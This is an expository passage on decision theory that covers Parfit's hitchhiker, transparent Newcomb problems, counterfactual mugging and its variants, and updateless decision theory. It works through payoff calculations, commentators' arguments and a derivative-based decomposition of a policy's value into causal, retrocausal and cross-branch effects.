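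Newcomb's problem fits this model less well, because the agent may first hear of the boxes when she is already facing them. Spohn must say she was committed to one box all along without having thought about it, and he concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. *When to take one box, when to take two* objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. Spohn's account fits the hitchhiker case better, since the driver asks the hitchhiker for her decision in the desert. But she must also refuse to reconsider in the city, because a CDT agent who reconsiders there will keep the money.

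The other main reply to the case for paying is that paying cannot improve a past the agent has already observed. Whatever her chances once were, the traveller has been rescued, and paying cannot improve on that. The agent who sees two full boxes knows exactly what each option will get her, and taking both gets her $1,000 more. The same reasoning helps a CDT agent in XOR blackmail, where it stops her from paying $100 to a predictor that cannot affect whether she has termites.

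Yudkowsky and Soares answer that CDT and EDT agents would both have bound themselves in advance to leave the thousand, and that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is rational to behave as though one had. They add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before approaching the transparent boxes. If the predictor took the blindfold into account, she would face the ordinary Newcomb problem and expect $990,000 instead of $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. It is odd for a theory of rational choice to have her pay so much to avoid seeing something true and relevant. Finally, agents who intend to take both boxes hardly ever see the million.

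These points show that being disposed to make an exception once safe is harmful, but a traveller who has already reached the city gains nothing by paying. The one refuser in a hundred who gets the lift anyway keeps her $10,000 and has no reason to regret refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this conflict between the best disposition and the best act, which is familiar from Newcomb's problem. Calculating the payoffs cannot refute their view, because everyone agrees on what the payoffs are, whether judged from the desert or from the city.

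### Controlling the past and causing it

People who favour paying sometimes say that the traveller controls the past. They need only mean that whether the driver stopped depended on what she would decide, not that paying changes what he did. MacDermott and colleagues' analysis suggests that an agent in transparent Newcomb can do without even this claim. An updateless CDT agent, who chooses the decision rule with the best causal effects and ignores what she has since observed, would also leave the thousand, and her calculation includes only causes that precede their effects.

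Literal backward causation is a different idea, from debates about quantum theory. On some proposals, the measurements that experimenters choose later help determine how particles were prepared earlier, though nobody could use this to send a message to the past. *Another Triumph of Locality* (2026) dismisses the idea as an ad hoc addition to the theory with no physical mechanism. The driver's forecast has an ordinary mechanism, since he relies on signs of honesty that he can observe in the desert. The coin toss in the city shows the difference between the two ideas. If paying literally caused the earlier rescue, travellers whose coin told them to pay would have been more likely to get the lift, even though the driver could not have foreseen the toss.

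Few writers have seen literal backward causation in Newcomb's problem. According to *When to take one box, when to take two*, Nozick excluded it when he first published the puzzle. McKay (2004) considered whether someone facing a perfect predictor might have reason to believe in it, but thought it raised too many new problems and turned to the possibility of cheating instead. Schmidt (1998) argued that a problem with a highly accurate predictor is best seen as involving backward causation, but *When to take one box, when to take two* finds none in his scenario in the ordinary sense. This matters because a CDT agent who believed that her choice caused the box to be full would take one box.

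Spohn calls backward causation absurd. His diagram of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the act to the prediction, but he calls it a "shadow arrow", which appears because the diagram omits the earlier decision that caused both. The two 2026 papers on Newcomb's problem also reject backward causation. *When to take one box, when to take two* holds that causation cannot go backwards in time, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* calls an effect of the act on the prediction logically impossible, because the prediction comes first. This second claim is too strong unless causes come before their effects by definition, since the quantum proposals may be wrong without being contradictory. As Spohn observes, the CDT argument requires only that the prediction be causally independent of the act, and placing the prediction earlier makes that independence easier to see.

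*When to take one box, when to take two* also describes a predictor that a CDT agent could influence through ordinary forward causation. It argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If the simulation were conscious, a participant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulated one. The possibility that she was the simulated one would give her a causal reason to take one box, because her choice would then lead the predictor to put in the million. This works only if the simulated participant cares how much the real one gets. The argument does not apply to the traveller, whose driver can spot a lie without simulating anyone, and a CDT agent who reaches the city still keeps the $10,000.

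## Effects on branches the agent is not in

The traveller who pays her driver has already benefited from being someone who would pay, because she would probably have died in the desert otherwise. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays gets nothing for her money, before or afterwards. The only one who benefits is the agent she would have been if a coin had landed the other way.

### Counterfactual mugging

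Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $100, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $10 on tails. Omega is honest and almost never wrong. It explains the arrangement to her and then tells her that the coin landed tails.

| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
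| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The amounts come from Diffractor. On average, a policy of paying loses 0.5 × 10 = $5 from the tails branch and gains 0.5 × 100 = $50 from the heads branch, so it is $45 better than refusing. Paying can still be better if Omega is an imperfect predictor. If Omega predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability *a*, the average gain from being a payer is 50 × (2*a* − 1) − 5 dollars, which is positive when *a* exceeds 0.55.

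The agent decides in the history where the coin lands tails, and her decision changes what happens in the history where it lands heads. Neither history continues the other, so the effect is cross-branch, at least if Omega makes its forecast after the coin lands. Her policy does not influence the coin, so she has an even chance of hearing Omega's request whether or not she would pay. In the hitchhiker's case, by contrast, the payer does better only because she is more likely to reach the city.

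Vladimir Nesov named the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong. In his version, Omega asks for $100 if the coin lands tails and would have given $10,000 if it had landed heads, so before the toss a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. Nesov ruled out several easy reasons for paying: the agent hears of the deal only after the toss, she will never meet Omega again, and nothing else in the world depends on what she does. For readers who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, he adds that the coin lands tails in nearly all worlds, so few other versions of the agent receive the money.

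The idea slightly predates its name. A comment under Nesov's post points to a 2007 report in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran describes an example from Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. She can give a beggar a penny, and a god gives her a gold coin if she would have given a beggar a penny. Von Korff observed that if this were the only way to get food, others would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread. But that depends on the meetings being daily, so that a generous traveller soon meets a god herself, whereas Nesov's agent gets only one coin toss.

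Cross-branch effects can also occur without an Omega. One of Diffractor's examples comes from One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a party game in which players have secret roles and the villagers try to find the werewolf. The researcher Scott Garrabrant won't tell anyone which side he is on, even when he is a villager. If he lied as the werewolf, he would risk being caught by players who are good at spotting lies, and staying silent protects him only if he also does it as a villager. So he makes himself slightly worse off in the games where he is a villager to protect himself in the games where he is the werewolf.

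According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay Omega, but a UDT agent pays. The CDT agent refuses because paying would only lose her $10. The EDT agent refuses because she already knows that the coin landed tails, so learning that she is a payer would not be good news. The UDT agent pays because a policy of paying earns $45 on average.

### From a commitment to a payment

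The usual argument for paying begins before the coin toss. If the agent had known about the deal then, she would have committed to paying. She made no such commitment, but that should make no difference, because she should still judge her choice by the average payoff over both branches, using the probabilities from before she saw the coin. A critic can reject any of these steps.

Hardly anyone denies that the commitment would have been worth making. Nesov suggests a contract under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if she refuses Omega its $100, and a CDT agent who heard of it in time would sign. The doubt is about which other predictors she might meet. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces No-mega, who asks for nothing and rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega appears with probability *p* and pays such people $100, and otherwise Omega appears and tosses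 its coin. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 45 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 100 × *p*, so the agent should commit to paying only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%.

One reply is that Omega has actually appeared and No-mega has not. An updateless agent can't easily use this reply, because she is not supposed to disregard a possibility just because she has seen that it didn't happen. A better reply for her is that she never had reason to think No-mega more likely than another being who rewards people for *paying* Omega, so their effects on her expected payoff roughly cancel. The commitment is then still worth making, but only if she holds certain beliefs about which predictors exist.

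The agent doesn't need a contract, because on heads Omega rewards anyone who would have paid on tails. An agent who simply pays therefore does as well as one who had signed. Another commenter argues that people who want to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation should do it when the situation arises. The commenter imagines Omega telling an agent that the coin landed heads and that the agent would have received $10,000 if Omega had not predicted a refusal. Half of all refusers are in that position, and they have good reason to wish they were payers.

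The critic can answer that the problem differs from Newcomb's here. An agent who takes one box finds the million there, and so learns that she was effectively committed to one-boxing all along. When an agent refuses Omega, she learns that she was not committed to paying, but this has cost her nothing because the coin landed tails. She can agree that being a payer was the better bet before the toss and still be glad that she isn't one. She can even keep the $10 this Omega is asking for and resolve to pay every Omega she meets from now on.

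But such an agent treats today's Omega differently from tomorrow's only because of when she started thinking about the problem. Anyone reading about counterfactual mugging is thinking about it in advance. She knows that the coin may land tails, and she has worked out that paying is the better plan if it does. When it lands tails, she learns nothing that the plan had not allowed for, so if she then refuses to pay because it landed tails, she did not really have that plan.

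A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post by the researcher Abram Demski, gives a more formal version of this argument. If an agent could rewrite herself today into someone who would pay Omega tomorrow, then by ordinary expected-utility reasoning she should do it. Agents whose decision theory has them refuse to pay would therefore abandon that theory if they could. Diffractor concludes that if an AI system will predictably replace its decision procedure as soon as it can modify itself, its designers' work on that procedure is wasted.

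It is less certain that UDT agents would keep UDT. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) wrote that he knew of no theorem showing that they would. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results of this kind for several versions of the theory. Even a full proof would only address what an agent should turn herself into when she has the chance, and Nesov's agent never had it.

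### What the agent already knows

Most people who refuse do so because the agent knows the coin landed tails. The $45 is an average over two outcomes, and she is certain that one of them didn't happen. She accepts that she would have missed out on $100 if the coin had landed heads, but denies that this bears on what to do now, so reminding her of it doesn't answer her objection.

The traveller in the city can make a similar argument, but she faces evidence against it that Omega's victim does not. If equal numbers of payers and refusers set out across the desert and the driver is 99% accurate, payers at the cash machine outnumber refusers by 99 to 1. In Omega's case, there are as many refusers as payers after the coin lands tails, and each refuser is $10 richer than a payer. A page on LessWrong credits Nesov with observing that the slogan "Rationalists Should Win", which one-boxers like to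 quote, could be read as a reason to keep the money.

The same page reports Yudkowsky's view that most people would agree to pay if Omega often made such offers. With a fresh coin each time, a payer can expect $4,500 from a hundred offers. But a payer who gets many offers collects much of the money herself, so the intuition that she should pay gives little support to paying an Omega who comes only once.

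The best reply in favor of paying is that seeing tails gives the agent no reason to stop caring about the heads branch. Before the toss, a dollar on heads mattered to her as much as a dollar on tails. If she refuses, she is acting as though dollars on heads were worth nothing, and she would have paid up to $45 beforehand to stop herself from acting that way. The refuser replies that her goals never changed. She always wanted money that she would actually have, and now she knows which money that is. It is hard to see what further fact could settle this, since both sides agree about the coin, the payoffs and what it would have been best to promise.

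A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* tries to make the case more familiar. Two lottery tickets are left, at $100 each, and one will win $10,000. The seller calls while the agent is out, so her neighbour Bob buys a ticket for her with his own money and picks the losing one. One reader thinks she owes Bob the $100. Others point out that she has to go on living near Bob and may want him to do the same again, and that Bob might have handed over the winnings whether or not she would have repaid him. Without those features, fewer people might feel she owed him anything.

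An agent could also pay without caring about the heads branch. If Omega makes its forecasts by simulating people, an agent who hears that the coin landed tails may be the simulation. In that case the coin really landed heads, and by paying she earns the real agent $100. If she gives each possibility an even chance and cares about the real agent's money, paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, the same figure as before. The figures match only if Omega runs exactly one simulation. If it ran two, she might put her chance of being real at one in three, and by the same reasoning she would pay $110 on tails to gain $100 on heads, a deal that loses $5 on average.

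### A version in which refusers always lose

Refusing to pay is harder to defend in a symmetrical variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $100 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| She would pay on | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both results | +$90 | +$90 |
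| Heads only | −$10 | +$100 |
| Tails only | +$100 | −$10 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

An agent who treats Omega's prediction of what she would do if the coin landed the other way as settled, and considers only what paying will bring her now, keeps her $10. She gains nothing however the coin lands, while someone who would always pay gains $90. Each decision to pay costs $10 on its own branch and brings $100 on the other, so each is worth $45 on average. A UDT agent sees the variant as two counterfactual muggings joined together.

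Someone who refuses in the ordinary mugging can consistently pay here. She reasons similarly on heads and tails, so if she pays, Omega has probably predicted that she would also have paid on the other result, and she receives the $100 herself. One-boxers reason this way in Newcomb's problem. Omega could weaken the connection by asking for $10 on heads and $50 on tails, since an agent might then pay one sum and refuse the other. She would still do better with a policy of paying both, which nets her $90 on heads and $50 on tails.

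The variant therefore counts against always ignoring what Omega predicts about another branch, but not against the refuser's narrower claim that she has no reason to pay when only the other branch will benefit.

### All-upside and mixed-upside updatelessness

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases by who benefits when an agent ignores some of what she knows. In an all-upside case, she does better in the situation she is in. In a mixed-upside case, which Demski illustrates with counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves she no longer believes in, and whether the exchange is a good one depends on her prior.

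His example with no downside is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out its forecast before she chooses. If she treats that forecast as fixed, she takes both boxes, and a predictor that understands this leaves the closed box empty. If she chooses without using the forecast, she takes only the closed box and gets the million.

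Demski gives no formal test, but a natural one is to compare the two policies under every possible chance outcome. The case is mixed-upside if the updateless policy leaves the agent worse off under any of those outcomes, and all-upside otherwise.

| Case | Kind of effect | When the updateless policy does worse | Upside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, perfect driver | Retrocausal | Never | All |
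| XOR blackmail | Retrocausal | Never | All |
| Alice and Bob | Retrocausal | When Bob steals anyway | Mixed |
| Counterfactual mugging | Cross-branch | On tails | Mixed |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | Cross-branch | Never | All |

Retrocausal cases are often all-upside and cross-branch cases are often mixed, but the table has an exception to each pattern. Suppose that whenever Bob would steal from someone who pursues thieves, he would also steal from someone who lets them go. Alice's readiness to pursue him then saves her $50 on 48 days in a hundred and costs her an extra $100 on two, so her case is mixed although the effect on Bob is retrocausal. The hitchhiker's case also becomes mixed if the driver is only 99% accurate, because a few travellers who would have got a lift if they had been refusers die in the desert.

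Diffractor classifies the problems by where in the tree the predictor acts, and Demski by whether the policy leaves anyone worse off. Demski's distinction seems to explain more of the disagreement about paying. In the mugging, the agent should pay only if her prior chance of heads is above 1 in 11, so a critic can always dispute the prior. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a policy of paying gains her $90 whatever the odds.

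A commenter under Demski's post proposes another way to distinguish the cases. Omega's victim exists whether or not she pays, but an agent in Agent Simulates Predictor can rule out her own situation by acting differently. This is close to Diffractor's distinction, since a retrocausal effect changes the chance that the agent will ever face the decision. A reply accepts the point but allows that whether an agent can rule out her situation and who gains from her choice could be separate questions, as they are for Alice.

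Demski thinks all-upside and mixed-upside cases may need separate mechanisms. A decision theory can secure all-upside gains without securing mixed-upside ones, but it seems unlikely that any natural theory would do the reverse. He hopes for firm guarantees in all-upside cases and expects compromises in mixed-upside ones.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

Omega can also use a digit of pi, far beyond any that the agent knows, instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks her for $10. If it is even, Omega gives her $100, provided that she would have paid had it been odd. Omega tells her that the digit is odd. Before learning this, she would have thought odd and even equally likely, so her expected gain from being willing to pay was $45, as with the coin. But unlike the coin, the digit could not have turned out differently, so the branch on which she collects the money was possible only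 as far as she knew.

If her earlier ignorance sets the standard, she should pay as before, but that standard can't always apply. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagines Omega asking for $1 because it would have given $100 if the second prime number had been 4. Few people would pay, although they once didn't know what a prime number was. The agent has to set aside enough mathematics to see the offer as a fair gamble while keeping enough to understand it. Demski sees no clear line between the mathematics to set aside and the mathematics to keep. If the deal depends on whether some large number is prime, it is unclear how many quick primality tests she may apply before judging the odds.

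Another commenter models the problem with programs, using Nesov's amounts. The agent looks for short proofs about what each option would yield. Omega can search proofs long enough to simulate the agent, but only even longer proofs would reveal the digit. The agent finds a short proof that paying yields −100 for one value of the digit and 10,000 for the other, a total of 9,900. It finds no proof that refusing yields more, so it pays.

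UDT's apparent success here depends on what the agent fails to prove. She pays only because she doesn't clearly know what would happen if she refused. As far as she can prove, the digit might be easy for Omega to work out, in which case this Omega would reward every agent, whether or not they pay. She can't rule this out, because an agent too weak to find the digit is also too weak to prove that it is hard to find.

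She might do better with probabilities than with proofs. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and an agent using it could become confident from experience that certain digits are hard to compute. She could then think briefly, choose a policy and stick to it. But if she thinks too briefly, her early beliefs may be so poor that the policy is terrible, and if she thinks for too long, she learns the digit and refuses.

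How Omega chooses the statement also matters. If it looks for false statements and promises money only if they are true, it will never pay anybody, and people who give it money lose $10 each time. If it is equally likely to pick a true statement, a policy of paying earns the usual $45 on average. An agent can know which sort of Omega she is dealing with even if she can't judge any individual statement.

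### Observations and computations

One solution, proposed by a commenter in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), is to be updateless about observations but not about computations. An agent who follows this rule pays if Omega uses a coin toss. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead, she pays only if she hasn't yet worked out the digit.

Under this rule, an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. An agent who is updateless about logic, by contrast, has to settle her policy before she has thought much about anything, which is dangerous if others are doing the same. In a commitment race, for instance, each party to a bargain hurries to commit to a tough demand before working out what the other will do. The commenter accepts that the rule loses money when an Omega uses mathematical facts in place of coin flips, but doubts that such offers are common.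 An agent who expected many of them could, for example, build a second agent to handle them.

Soto objects that philosophers since Quine have doubted whether anyone can separate knowledge gained by reasoning from knowledge gained by experience, and that an agent who reads a digit of pi off a calculator's screen seems to be using both. The commenter replies that the rule need only cover calculations the agent performs internally. Soto is more worried that some other agents may exploit their logical ignorance by committing early, and that bargaining among powerful AI systems could create many situations with the same structure as the pi version of the mugging. The commenter asks for an example in which being updateless about logic would help, and says Soto's discussion of bargaining reads more like a warning against it.

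Agent Simulates Predictor is a more direct problem for the rule. The agent learns the predictor's forecast by computing it. If she updates on this result, she takes both boxes and finds one of them empty. She misses out on the million in a case where no choice would lose her money, so even people who refuse to pay Omega might want her to ignore what she knows.

### The same coin every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought the agent $10,000 every week instead. A UDT agent who values each additional dollar equally will keep paying forever if she pays once. After a hundred weeks, she has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch in which she would have received $1 million.

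Demski expects many people who would pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth week. He later conceded that the story mainly persuades people who already share his doubts. One commenter observed that Omega might as well have come once and asked for the money in instalments.

In his stronger example, Lizard World, an agent's prior gives her an even chance of living on Earth or in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update. She finds herself on Earth. An updating agent can now ignore the lizards, but a UDT agent still counts their reward. If one Omega will make her the $10 offer on Earth, she refuses it whenever the lizards' reward for refusers exceeds $45. If the prior chance of Lizard World were 1%, she would refuse for any reward above $4,455.

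An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will include many strange possibilities like these. Demski worried that they could keep determining a UDT agent's behaviour no matter how much of Earth the agent observed. A commenter replied that for every world that rewards an action, another may penalise it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but thought the rewards and penalties were unlikely to cancel completely.

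His proposed remedy, open-minded updatelessness, is to let the agent revise the prior itself. Suppose the designers of a UDT system want it to use the human prior but have two candidates and can't tell which is correct. Acting on the wrong one, or on a mixture of the two, would be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one, so they would want the system to find out which is correct and drop the other. Demski argues that people also don't know exactly which prior they endorse, so they should change theirs as they find out. One commenter, describing an earlier formulation of the idea, says that an agent might revise her prior because she becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how priors ought to be chosen.

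An open-minded agent can therefore stop obeying the lizards once she decides she was wrong to take them so seriously. It is harder for her to justify refusing the weekly mugging this way, because a coin landing tails is no evidence that even odds were a mistake. She has a better excuse for refusing in the pi version, since she had given even odds to something that could not be true.

Demski also considers an agent who slowly lets old observations into the prior, and so pays for a while and then stops. The agents on the two branches could also bargain with each other. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will come five times, and the bargain maximises the product of what she ends up with on each branch. Paying once leaves her with $400 on the tails branch and $10,500 on the heads branch, for a product of 4,200,000. Paying twice gives 300 × 20,500 = 6,150,000, and paying three times gives 200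 × 30,500 = 6,100,000, so she pays twice. But maximising that product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of her money, so an ordinary UDT agent for whom each extra dollar mattered less than the last could also stop at two. Demski also concedes that the agent on the tails branch has no motive to bargain, because the agent on the heads branch has nothing to offer her.

Another commenter doubts that anyone can tell in advance which updates are safe, because a predictor could punish an agent for revising the beliefs she endorses just as easily as for noticing how a coin landed. Demski is willing to assume that no such predictors exist to get clean results, as long as the agents the theory describes behave fairly sensibly when they do meet one.

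## How large each effect is

Switching Alice's predictors off one at a time showed that her choice depends on Bob's forecast, but it did not measure how much each kind of effect is worth to her. Diffractor's decision rule adds causal, retrocausal and cross-branch terms, so all three must be in the same unit, which is expected utility.

### Splitting the gain from one action

Kosoy's updating rule already splits prior expected utility at the history *h* where the agent decides:

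*V* = *P*(*h*) × *E*[*U* given *h*] + *P*(not *h*) × *E*[*U* given not *h*],

where *E* stands for average utility. Suppose the agent slightly raises *x*, the probability of one action at *h*, and leaves the rest of its policy alone. Any of these quantities may change, and whatever probability *h* gains, the alternatives to *h* lose. The rate at which *V* changes is then the sum of three parts:

- value inside the branch: *P*(*h*) × d*E*[*U* given *h*]/d*x*
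- the branch's own probability: d*P*(*h*)/d*x* × (*E*[*U* given *h*] − *E*[*U* given not *h*])
- value elsewhere: *P*(not *h*) × d*E*[*U* given not *h*]/d*x*

This three-part formula is a new derivation and does not come from Diffractor's posts. The closest published work is the discussion of Kosoy's rule in the fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, which does not write out the derivatives.

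Counterfactual mugging is the easiest case to check. If the agent would pay with probability *p* on tails, she loses an average of 10*p* dollars on tails and receives an average of 100*p* dollars from a perfect predictor on heads. Per unit of *p*, raising *p* changes expected value by 0.5 × (−10) = −5 dollars in the tails branch and 0.5 × 100 = 50 dollars in the heads branch. It has no effect on the coin. The total is the familiar $45, whatever the starting value of *p*.

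Value inside the branch captures only causal effects, because it depends only on what can happen at *h* or later. The branch's own probability captures only retrocausal effects, because it depends only on the chances at earlier stages of *h*. Value elsewhere is less pure. Suppose Bob might steal either $50 or a bicycle, and Alice's readiness to pursue him over the $50 makes him leave the bicycle alone without changing how often he takes the money. Bob decides at the start of the day, so the effect is retrocausal by the positional test. But her chance of losing the $50 stays the same, so the formula counts the whole benefit as value elsewhere. (XOR blackmail raises a different difficulty, because the homeowner can't see whether she has termites.)

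### Why the baseline matters

The derivative measures a small change from some baseline policy, which is the policy the agent is assumed to follow already. In Parfit's hitchhiker, suppose the driver gives a lift with probability *p* to a traveller who would pay with probability *p*. If she values her life at *L* dollars and the fare is $10,000, then

*V* = *p* × (*L* − 10,000*p*).

The three parts are −10,000*p* inside the branch, *L* − 10,000*p* from the branch's own probability, and 0 elsewhere. The cost inside the branch is zero for a traveller who never pays, because she never reaches the city, and the full $10,000 for one who always pays. The sizes of the causal and retrocausal effects of paying therefore depend on how likely she is to pay, even though the driver, the fare and the value of her life stay the same.

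If *L* is $1,000,000, the total is positive at every baseline, so the traveller should always pay. But suppose the lift is worth only $15,000 to her because she would probably find her own way out. If she always pays, the parts are −10,000 and 5,000. The total is then −5,000, so she would gain by paying slightly less often. The parts cancel at *p* = 0.75, where they are −7,500 and 7,500. Her average gain there is $5,625, compared with $5,000 if she always pays.

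Alice's case is more difficult. Suppose she pursues a thief with probability *p*, and Bob and the insurer respond in proportion. Then, as *p* rises from 0 to 1, the chance of a theft falls from 0.5 to 0.02 and the chance of a surcharge from 0.2 to 0.1.

| Alice's baseline | Inside the branch | The branch's own probability | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lets the theft go | −50.00 | +23.04 | +0.50 | −26.46 |
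| Always pursues | −2.00 | +71.52 | +0.98 | +70.50 |

If Alice lets thieves go, Bob steals on half of all days. A small increase in her readiness to pursue is then expensive because there are many thefts to pursue, and each theft it prevents saves her only about $50. If she always pursues, thefts are rare and each one costs her $150, so deterrence costs her less and saves her more per theft prevented. Her average loss peaks at about $29.61, when she pursues 27% of the time. A UDT1.0 agent compares the two actions directly and pursues, which is $22.02 better than letting the theft go. But an agent who starts by letting thieves go and considers only small changes will never start pursuing them.

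In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use the total derivative to test policies. A policy passes if no small shift towards any action would raise its prior expected utility. They prove that the best policy always passes when a predictor's response varies smoothly with the agent's policy. They also show that the policies that pass are the ones a CDT agent could stick to, given suitable beliefs about whether she might be in a simulation.

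Bad policies can pass too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her identical twin Theodora, who has to choose twice and forgets her first choice before making the second. Dorothea gets 2 units of utility for defecting and 3 more if Theodora cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

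1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Three policies pass the test for Dorothea: never cooperating, which averages 2.08; cooperating about 36% of the time, which averages 1.68; and cooperating about 88% of the time, which averages 2.19. The 36% policy is the worst of all available policies. It passes because the derivative is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, and Alice's 27% policy passes for the same reason.

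The derivative can also miss an effect entirely if the predictor responds abruptly. Suppose the driver stops for anyone whose probability of paying exceeds one half. A traveller who always pays could pay slightly less often without risking her lift, so the parts are −10,000, 0 and 0. The zero for the branch's own probability is correct for small changes, but a traveller who refused outright because of it would be left in the desert. Cooper and colleagues find that with some abrupt predictors, no reasonable beliefs about being in a simulation make the best policy acceptable to a CDT agent.

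### Actions with no effect of their own

The value of an action may also depend on what the agent does at other histories. Dai found a case like this after proposing UDT1.0, and it led him to UDT1.1. Omega copies the agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

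Suppose the agent plays A with probability *p* on seeing 1 and with probability *q* on seeing 2. The copies differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, so the gain from playing A more often on seeing 1 is

10 × (1 − 2*q*).

Playing A is worth $10 more than playing B if the other copy always plays B, $10 less if the other copy always plays A, and the same if the other copy is equally likely to do either. The size of the effect therefore depends on what the other copy does, unlike in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where each decision to pay is worth $45 whatever the agent does on the other branch.

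A UDT1.0 agent chooses one row of its policy at a time, so it has to predict what its copy will do. Suppose it thinks that if it plays A, its copy will too. By symmetry, it also thinks that if it plays B, its copy will too, so both options are worth nothing. Suppose instead that it expects its copy to do the opposite of whatever it does. Then both options are worth $10, and it may as well pick A. But its copy reasons the same way and also picks A, so neither gets any money.

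UDT1.1 solves the problem by comparing complete policies, each a table that lists every copy's choice. In two of the four possible tables, the copies choose differently. If both copies break the tie between these two by the same rule, they pick the same table, and each follows its own row.

One commenter replied that a UDT1.0 agent could also win if it already believed that it would play A on seeing 1 and B on seeing 2. This is correct under the formula, since each choice is then the best response to the other. But it requires assuming the coordination that the theory was meant to produce, and another commenter called it cheating.

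*Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent can settle on the smaller of two payoffs. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. She gets nothing if she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If *q* is the probability that she would choose $20 on the other result, choosing $20 on this one is worth 20*q* dollars on average and choosing $10 is worth 10 × (1 − *q*). A UDT1.0 agent therefore takes the $10 if she thinks *q* is below one third. If she thinks this whichever way the coin lands, she always takes the $10, which makes her low estimate of *q* correct. A UDT1.1 agent always takes the $20.

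Diffractor compares the versions of the agent at different histories to players in a game who all have the same utility function. Such players can still get stuck in an arrangement that none of them can improve alone.

### Locally affine environments

In some environments, the effect of an action on the next observation doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. Diffractor calls an environment *locally affine* if, at every history, the chance of each next observation is a constant plus a weighted sum of the agent's action probabilities. Alice's environment is locally affine as long as Bob and the insurer respond in proportion to her probability of pursuing.

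Many other environments are approximately locally affine near a given baseline, just as a smooth curve looks straight from close up. But the approximation can fail further away. Suppose the driver gives a lift with probability *p*² to a traveller who would pay with probability *p*. Near *p* = 1, the straight-line approximation is 2*p* − 1, which gives a −100% chance of a lift when the traveller never pays (*p* = 0). Diffractor therefore distinguishes *strong* locally affine environments, which return valid probabilities for every policy, from the looser kind, in which the numbers only have to add up to 1.

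Locally affine environments take far fewer numbers to describe than general ones. In the ten-step tree with two actions and two observations, a general environment needs a separate probability at each of 1,023 histories for each of 2^1023 deterministic policies. A locally affine environment needs only a constant and 1,023 weights at each history, or 1,047,552 numbers in total. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* suggests a further reduction. An agent might learn from experience that keeping secrets tends to help, and could act on this without working out which situations benefit. It would then need to record roughly one number for each future history, instead of one for each pair of histories.

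### Influence measures

The weights in a locally affine environment show how strongly each decision affects each observation. With two actions and two observations, each numbered 0 and 1, the weight of history *h* at history *g* is the change in the chance of observation 1 at *g* when the agent switches from action 0 to action 1 at *h*. The weight is negative if the switch makes observation 1 less likely. Diffractor calls the full set of weights at *g* the signed influence measure of *g*. The influence measure, written *m*_g(*h*), uses their absolute values.

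If *m*_g(*h*) is 0.03, switching the action at *h* changes the chance of the next observation at *g* by three percentage points. Alice's decision at history 1 has an influence of 0.48 on the start of the day, where it cuts the chance of a theft from 0.5 to 0.02. It has an influence of 0.1 on whether she gets a surcharge after a quiet day, and of 1 on whether she pays for a pursuit.

An effect's importance depends on probability as well as influence, because a large influence on something very unlikely may hardly matter. If μ(*g*) is the probability of reaching *g* under the baseline policy, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, then the action at *h* can change prior expected utility through *g* by at most about μ(*g*) × *m*_g(*h*). The agent always passes through the start of the tree, so the limit there is *m*_∅(*h*). At *h* itself, the limit is roughly μ(*h*), the probability of reaching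 *h*.

Diffractor derives a rule of thumb from this. Retrocausal effects tend to determine the choice if an action's influence on the start exceeds the probability of the history where the agent takes it, and ordinary consequences tend to determine it if the probability is larger. Alice's case fits the rule at both baselines. If she lets thieves go, she reaches history 1 with probability 0.5, just above her influence of 0.48, and the $50 cost of pursuing outweighs the $23.04 gain from deterrence. If she always pursues, she reaches history 1 with probability 0.02, and the gain from deterrence easily outweighs the cost.

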